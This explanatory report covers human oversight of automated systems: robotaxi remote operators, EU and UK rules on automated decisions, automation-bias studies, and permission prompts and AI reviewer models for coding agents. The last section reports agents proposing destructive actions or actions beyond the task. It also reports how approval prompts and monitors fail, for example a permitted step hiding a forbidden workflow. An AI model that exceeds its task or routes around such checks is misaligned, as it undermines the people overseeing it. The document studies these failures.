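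Tesla's taxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, a role much like Rafaela Vasquez's in the Uber test car. Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's count of federal crash reports. The change was slow, and in August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of that month, about half of what Waymo drives in a week.

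Tesla's remote staff can do more than Waymo's. Tesla told Senator Markey in March 2026 that its staff can advise the car, change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets a stuck car get out of the way without waiting for somebody to reach it, which would have helped the officer in Austin.

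The remote drivers have had trouble even at those speeds. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes:

- In July 2025 a remote operator took over a car that would not go forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026 an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026 an operator recovering a car from a dead-end road in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

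Crash reports leave out remote interventions that went well, so it isn't telling, as Electrek suggests, that every intervention in them ended in a collision. Motorhead's figures are more useful. By November, Motorhead had found that a remote driver was in control in five of the 43 crashes reported by Tesla's taxi service. That is 12% of the crashes, and remote operators presumably drove far less than 12% of the distance, but they were usually driving because the software had already failed there. In more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's taxi company Zoox, no remote driver was in control.

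In four of the five crashes, the taxi had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over, so the operator was a required human for getting it moving again. Tesla nevertheless told regulators that its automated system was engaged in all five.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing Fifth Street against the light at Market Street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody aboard. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

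The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it began moving again to reach a safer place to stop. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and checked before moving again.

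The taxi pulled over to try to reach the minimal risk condition required of a Level 4 car. The safest place was where it had already stopped, although a car at the kerb is usually safer than one blocking traffic.

Cruise's taxi contacted remote staff after the collision but pulled over on its own, without waiting for a reply. At 7 mph a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so even a worker who was already watching could hardly have understood the scene in time to act as a backup.

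A required human would probably have helped at that one step. If the taxi had needed somebody's approval to move after a collision, it would have stayed where it was while the worker looked at the video. Collisions are rare, so the rule would cause few delays, although a car waiting in a fast lane could cause a second crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how they behaved after a collision. Waymo asks staff to confirm a collision, but according to its letter to the Senate, the car is designed to pull over whether or not they do. Pulling over is safe only if the car can detect a person underneath it.

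The penalties were largely for what Cruise told the authorities afterwards. By the time its staff met state and federal officials on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff planned to rely on a video to show it, but connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view.

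- California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the danger to the public and the withheld information.
- The state's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, imposed a penalty of $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

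These total about $2.1 million. Cruise also reportedly settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. The chief executive resigned and Cruise dismissed nine other managers, but prosecutors charged no individual. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

In Tempe, prosecutors charged the test driver and cleared Uber. After the Cruise crash there was no driver to charge, and the remote workers had too little to do with the accident to make good scapegoats. Removing the driver seems to have removed the moral crumple zone too. But if Cruise had reported the dragging promptly, it might have avoided all the fines, leaving only the permit suspension and the settlement as penalties for the design.

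### Who counts as the driver

Police can't ticket a driver when the car has none, so since 1 July 2026 California law has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when they see a car break a traffic law with its automated system on. According to Greenberg Traurig, the state considers these notices when it makes decisions about permits. This could matter more to a taxi company than a fine. The same law requires companies to provide a hotline for emergency services and a way to talk to remote staff through the car, and to be able to clear cars from an area within two minutes of a police request.

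Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, under an amendment to its road traffic act. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor isn't the driver and doesn't have to watch continuously. But if the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, it must stop and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. The human is therefore required at that step and a backup the rest of the time. The car's keeper is liable even when not at fault, as for a Level 3 car, and must also insure the supervisor, who is liable only for their own mistakes.

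Britain's Automated Vehicles Act divides responsibility for a driverless taxi between two roles, and the same company can hold both. On a journey with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to detect problems and respond to them. The authorised self-driving entity remains responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine either one or withdraw its permission to operate. An operator that left its control room unstaffed could therefore lose its licence even if every car drove perfectly.

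The United States has no equivalent federal law. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the car is safe. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. The bill would not specify who is liable after a crash, and injured people could still sue a company that had complied with it.

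A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against the draft (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). By June the full committee had passed a broader vehicle bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026), although a separate transport bill borrowed parts of the SELF DRIVE Act for commercial vehicles. The Act had not become law by early December, and the full committee does not appear to have voted on it. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration is drafting federal rules on how automated vehicles behave on the road.

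### How often is too often?

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars need help. His office argues that frequent help undermines the claim that the cars drive themselves. Waymo replies that the number of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them on their own. It also reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. A car that often requests help unnecessarily could well be safer than one that requests it too rarely.

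Waymo's ratio of one remote worker to 43 cars is compatible with very frequent help, so it doesn't show that the cars rarely need anyone. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If they spent half of that time answering requests, at 30 seconds each, they could answer about 700,000 a week. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than four million miles a week, so the same staff could answer one request every six miles or so. Waymo's real rate may be far lower. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars connected to remote staff every four to five miles, with one worker for every 15 to 20 cars.

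The more useful number is how often a car makes a "blocked stop", where it can't continue until a person answers. Waymo's figures imply about 10 miles of driving per paid trip, including miles driven empty. If blocked stops happen at random, the share of trips that need a human at least once is 1 − e^(−10/m), where m is the average number of miles between blocked stops.

| Miles between blocked stops | Trips that need a human |
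|---|---|
| 5 | 86% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

At one blocked stop every 14 miles, about half of all trips would fail without remote staff, so calling those staff a backup for the service as a whole would be misleading. "Backup" is a fair description if the rate is one every 10,000 miles, even though the few cars that get stuck still require a person. Where to draw the line between those rates is a matter of judgement, but outsiders could draw it if a company published its blocked stops. A high rate would mean that the service depends on its staff, but it would not make the cars dangerous, provided that they stop in safe places.

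Demand for remote staff can also rise well above its average. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat them as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation first. The company later said that a surge in requests had slowed replies and added to the congestion. If 3,000 cars each sent a request at the same moment, and each took 30 seconds to answer, 70 workers would need more than 20 minutes to answer them all. According to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), power-outage malfunctions and Fourth of July traffic jams had brought the cars under public scrutiny in the city by the following summer.

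Companies can prepare for such surges. Zoox told the Senate that it takes taxis out of service or calls in more staff when its remote workers are too busy. Regulators could also set a minimum number of workers per car. A bill in Washington, D.C., would have given the city's taxi regulator that power (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*), but a council committee voted it down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). A fixed ratio would be crude anyway, because the number of workers a fleet needs depends on how many of its cars are likely to get stuck at once.

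## European limits on decisions made without a human

Rules for driverless taxis mostly specify what staff and equipment a company must have. Under European data protection law, whether a system is legal can also depend on what the human contributes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids making important decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. A bank can use a credit score as one piece of evidence if a loan officer really weighs each application. If the officer simply refuses everyone with a low score, using the score may be illegal. Article 22 therefore goes further than the do-nothing test, because a decision can count as made without a human even if the system needs a person's approval.

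### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from any decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects their legal position or has a comparably serious effect on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In the SCHUFA judgment (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that this protection is a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains.

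Under EU guidance, a company can't avoid the limits on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to press a button. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the human intervention can't be merely symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

A company may still automate a significant decision fully in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
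- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must be able to give their own point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

In these situations, a human reviews the decision only after it is made, and only if the affected person asks. The do-nothing test then applies to the applicant, because a refusal stands if the applicant does nothing. If one in ten wrongly refused people asks for a review, and every review succeeds, 90% of the wrongful refusals remain.

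### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

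The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision with a significant effect when the lender "draws strongly" on the score, even if the lender makes the final choice. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its method, and the bank generally couldn't explain it either, because it didn't know the method. The ruling makes such a score unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court had doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant provision covers using scores but not creating them.

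Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The legal status of SCHUFA's product therefore depends partly on how much thought its customers' staff give to each application.

A hypothetical example shows why the finding about refusals matters. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low credit scores, and the bank refuses 98% of them but accepts 80% of everyone else. Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility would be about 0.44 out of 1, but most of that comes from decisions about people with good scores. An applicant with a low score has only a 2% chance of a loan. For a law about individual rights, it makes sense to look at that applicant rather than the average.

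### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

A group of drivers, backed by a British union, took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and, according to BDK Advokati, told them the decision was final. The central dispute was over the human's role in the deactivations.

WageIndicator's *March 2021* summarises the first ruling, which Uber won. Software looked for signs of fraud, and two risk-team employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The judge concluded that there was human intervention. This was correct by the do-nothing test because, according to Uber, no driver would be deactivated unless both employees acted.

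In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports, so the decisions counted as solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* gives some of the reasons. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also produced no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning before deciding what to do. In practice, a company that relies on human review needs evidence that the review has an effect.

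The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the decisions. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a further ruling that October found that Uber had failed to comply and imposed a penalty of €584,000 plus €4,000 a day.

A separate case, which began with complaints by French drivers, led to a much larger penalty. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently if the low ratings continued. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in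 these decisions.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, a count that leaves out temporary suspensions and other years. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover.

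Uber was not prosecuted in Tempe, where its test driver took the blame. In Amsterdam, however, it could not defend itself by pointing to its human reviewers, because the court asked how much they had contributed to the decisions. Article 22 can therefore prevent a moral crumple zone, at least when the company relies on the human as a defence.

### Britain changes the test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU guidance and the Amsterdam court had already interpreted "solely" in roughly this way. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

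The larger change is in the test's consequences. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

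| Human's part in a significant decision | EU | Britain since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, before the decision | Article 22 does not apply | The special rules do not apply |
| None, or only symbolic | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data |
| Available afterwards on request | Required where an exception applies | Required |

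Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the change removes an existing right for most decisions. One advantage of the new rules is that a British company has less reason to hire people to rubber-stamp decisions, because it can admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. But the safeguards rely on people complaining, and those who most need a loan or a benefit may be the least able to contest a refusal.

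Companies still have to decide whether their reviewers count as human involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a "token gesture".

The European Commission has proposed a similar change to the EU's own rule. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) says the proposal would turn the prohibition into a conditional permission. It would also let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. An early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that governments had agreed their position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the Parliament and the Council must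 both approve any change.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 asks whether a human took part. The EU's AI Act of 2024 tries to ensure that the human is able to do the job. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for hiring, managing workers, scoring people's credit and controlling borders. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

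- understand what it can and can't do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These are mostly the powers of a backup human. The list does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system that ranks job applicants could comply even if no one intervenes. If its decisions are significant, Article 22 may still require more.

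Article 14 does require humans for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person on CCTV by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second confirmation as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

Two checks are much better than one only if the checkers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 9%. If the same lookalikes fool both checkers, the figure stays close to 30%. Uber also required two people on its risk team to agree, but this did not persuade the appeal court.

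The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must build in the necessary tools or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Oversight depends on both, because a bank can't fix a software company's score that gives its staff no usable information, and the software company can't stop the bank from allowing only 30 seconds per case. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its own obligations. The Act doesn't fine individual employees for missing an error, and it leaves compensation to other laws, such as the EU's product liability directive.

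The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The law firm VdA says they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products or acting as their safety components. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and hiring.

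### Green's case against oversight rules

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them into three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argued that all three rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which people mostly can't do.

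His second objection is that the rules do harm even when everyone follows them. A promise of oversight makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because critics hear that a human will catch the errors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges see a secret commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they could disregard it. When an error gets through, blame falls on the front-line worker and not on the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

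Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review and reject the plan. Article 14 requires less than this. It calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but doesn't require an experiment showing that awareness helps.

Green's argument about blame fits the Amsterdam ruling less well, because the court examined the reviewers' actual role and held the company responsible. However, the drivers needed a union, an appeal and two more years to get that result.

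### What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

Recent experiments mostly support Green's first objection. In 2025 Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. Some followed it even when they had a low opinion of its advice.

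That study used members of the public, but professionals did no better in a larger one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's help. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests a better stop button wouldn't have helped much, since many of them weren't looking for the discrimination that overseers are legally meant to catch.

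Experience helps only partly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
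| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the most experienced group of doctors had a detection rate (d in the earlier worked illustration) below one half. A hospital that counted these doctors as a safeguard would badly overestimate them.

However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert giving the same advice. This suggests that the problem may be deference to advice in general, in which case replacing the algorithm with a human adviser wouldn't solve it. The finding doesn't show that people catch errors.

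### Time, information and authority

Defenders of human review reply that these experiments test bad working conditions. Most participants had only the information the machine had, and no way to investigate further. The best evidence for this reply comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could draw on the phone call and on records that the score didn't fully reflect.

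Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that staff in the same county also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward was 9% under the staff's decisions and would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. But Alex Albright's 2019 study found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black.

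In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), people judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice from an AI harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made 199 people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by committing to their own choice first. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but people liked them least. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that extra time helped people move away from a wrong suggestion.

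Training can make human checks more accurate if it is thorough enough. White and colleagues (2015) tested people on face-recognition software used to check passport applications. Passport officers who worked with it daily did no better than students, who made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The AI Act's requirement for "competence" in the two-person check could therefore matter more than the number of people.

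Overall, the evidence supports review by people who know something the machine doesn't and can act on it. Such review is expensive. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and a company that bought the software to save on staff has little reason to allow more. Regulators could check the results by asking companies to plant known errors among the cases. If reviewers approve 90 out of 100 planted errors, their involvement is hard to call meaningful. A low override rate on its own proves less, because the system may simply be right most of the time. Programmers who approve an AI coding agent's actions face a similar problem, with far more decisions and often only seconds for each.

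## Coding agents and the approval prompt

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before it edited files or ran commands, which made the user a required human. Users approved nearly every request, and experiments suggest that many people miss even the dangerous ones. In 2026 Claude Code and its rival Cursor both made a second AI model the default reviewer, so for most actions the user is now a backup. The remaining dispute is over which actions, if any, should still require a person's approval.

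### Where the prompt stops the agent

The agent works in a loop. A user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model proposes an action, which might be opening a file, changing some code or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, perhaps an error message, and the model proposes the next action. This continues until the agent finishes or has a question, or the user interrupts. A command can do almost anything the user could do from the same keyboard, so the agent might run a harmless test in one step and delete a database in the next.

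A permission prompt pauses a coding agent between proposing a command and running it. The prompt shows the command and lets the user approve or reject it. If the user is away, the command does not run until they return and approve it.

The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor's agent describes settings ranging from a required human to almost no human involvement.

| Setting | Claude Code | Cursor | If the user does nothing |
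|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Manual mode | Allowlist mode with nothing on the list | The action waits |
| Allow a list | Permission rules | Allowlist mode | Listed actions run and others wait |
| Confine the agent | Optional sandbox | Optional sandbox in Allowlist mode; standard in Auto-review | Commands run, but can reach only certain files and networks |
| Let a second model review | Auto mode | Auto-review | Actions the model accepts run; it blocks the rest |
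| Approve everything | Bypass permissions | Run Everything | Almost everything runs |

Allow lists tend to grow. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that lets any Python program run in effect allows everything, because a Python program can, for example, delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

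A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without relying on anyone's attention, but users have to configure it for each new resource the agent needs to access.

The second model compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and blocks any that look destructive or out of bounds. The agent then usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands in auto mode, so one person can be a required human for deletions and a backup for everything else.

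Auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026, and by late November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Cursor made Auto-review the default for new users. Some existing users switched without meaning to. In *Run mode not respected*, a July 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about a pre-ticked box in an approval prompt. Approving a single command with the box ticked also turned on Auto-review for later ones. A Cursor employee agreed that the prompt wasn't clear enough about consent.

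### What the approval rate hides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company has since put the figure at 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests when there are many of them.

The rate alone can't prove that. Most of what a coding agent proposes is routine, so a user who studied every command would still approve nearly all of them. In the terms of the earlier worked illustration (b for bad actions, a for attention, d for detection and r for inattentive approval), the approval rate is

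a(1 − bd) + (1 − a)r

A single measured rate can't pin down four unknowns. These three invented users all approve 93% of requests:

| User | b | a | d | r | Bad actions approved, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, with an error-prone agent | 7% | 1 | 1 | Any | 0 of 70 |
| Reads half the time, with a better agent | 1% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.87 | About 5 of 10 |
| Never reads, with the better agent | 1% | 0 | Any | 0.93 | About 9 of 10 |

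Measuring how much protection the prompts give requires a separate approval rate for harmful requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an office agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55% of the unsafe ones.

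If the same people supervised an agent that made unsafe requests only 1% of the time, they would approve 91.3% of all requests, compared with 90.8% if they caught every unsafe one. A company looking only at its overall approval rate could hardly tell the two cases apart.

The volunteers did badly partly because a prompt shows one step at a time. In one example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. When the display included the user's original restriction and a log of the earlier steps, unsafe approvals fell to 32.5%. A display that connected the relevant steps reduced them to 24.2%, although the difference between those two displays could be due to chance.

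More information also took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the display that connected the steps. At 100 prompts a day, that adds up to 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 with the other display.

### Catching a dangerous command

The most direct evidence about coding agents comes from a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Willison, an independent software developer, pointed out that auto mode would still have missed 11%.

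Anthropic sells the product that performed best, and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code, but the gap is still very large. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people.

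Human review of the kind these testers did adds almost nothing to auto mode's check. Testers rejected only six commands that auto mode would have let through. Requiring approval from both the tester and the second model would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some users may choose manual approval because their work is riskier.

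People did better in an experiment with easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The requests were few and in plain language, such as one to buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. When a model handled some of the routine actions and referred the rest to the participants, they blocked 53.9%.

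A third set of participants wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants asked to approve each action. For 81% of the rules they chose "ask" over "allow" or "never", which made them required humans, but they then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a lapse.

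Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the coding test suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

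Even people who check an agent's code thoroughly may not check its commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Code review can't replace reading the command, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

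Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

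Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, the safest policy sends the human only some of the risky actions, to save attention for those. The model wasn't tested on human subjects, so it doesn't show how many requests are too many, but Anthropic's coding test suggests that 50 in a session may already be too many.

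### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents in ordinary use. The company analysed complete Claude Code sessions and about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the data because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading it.

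People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching for trouble, which would make them backups rather than required humans. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The product also started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some users may only have been changing a setting they never wanted.

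The interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Similarly, in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

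Watching an agent also gets harder as it works for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will follow every command for that long, and research on driving gives little reason to think they could.

The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. During such a pause the user is a required human, but the model determines when the pause happens. These pauses help only if the model detects its own uncertainty. Auto mode, which has since become the default, encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions,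 so the February figures may overstate how often it now stops.

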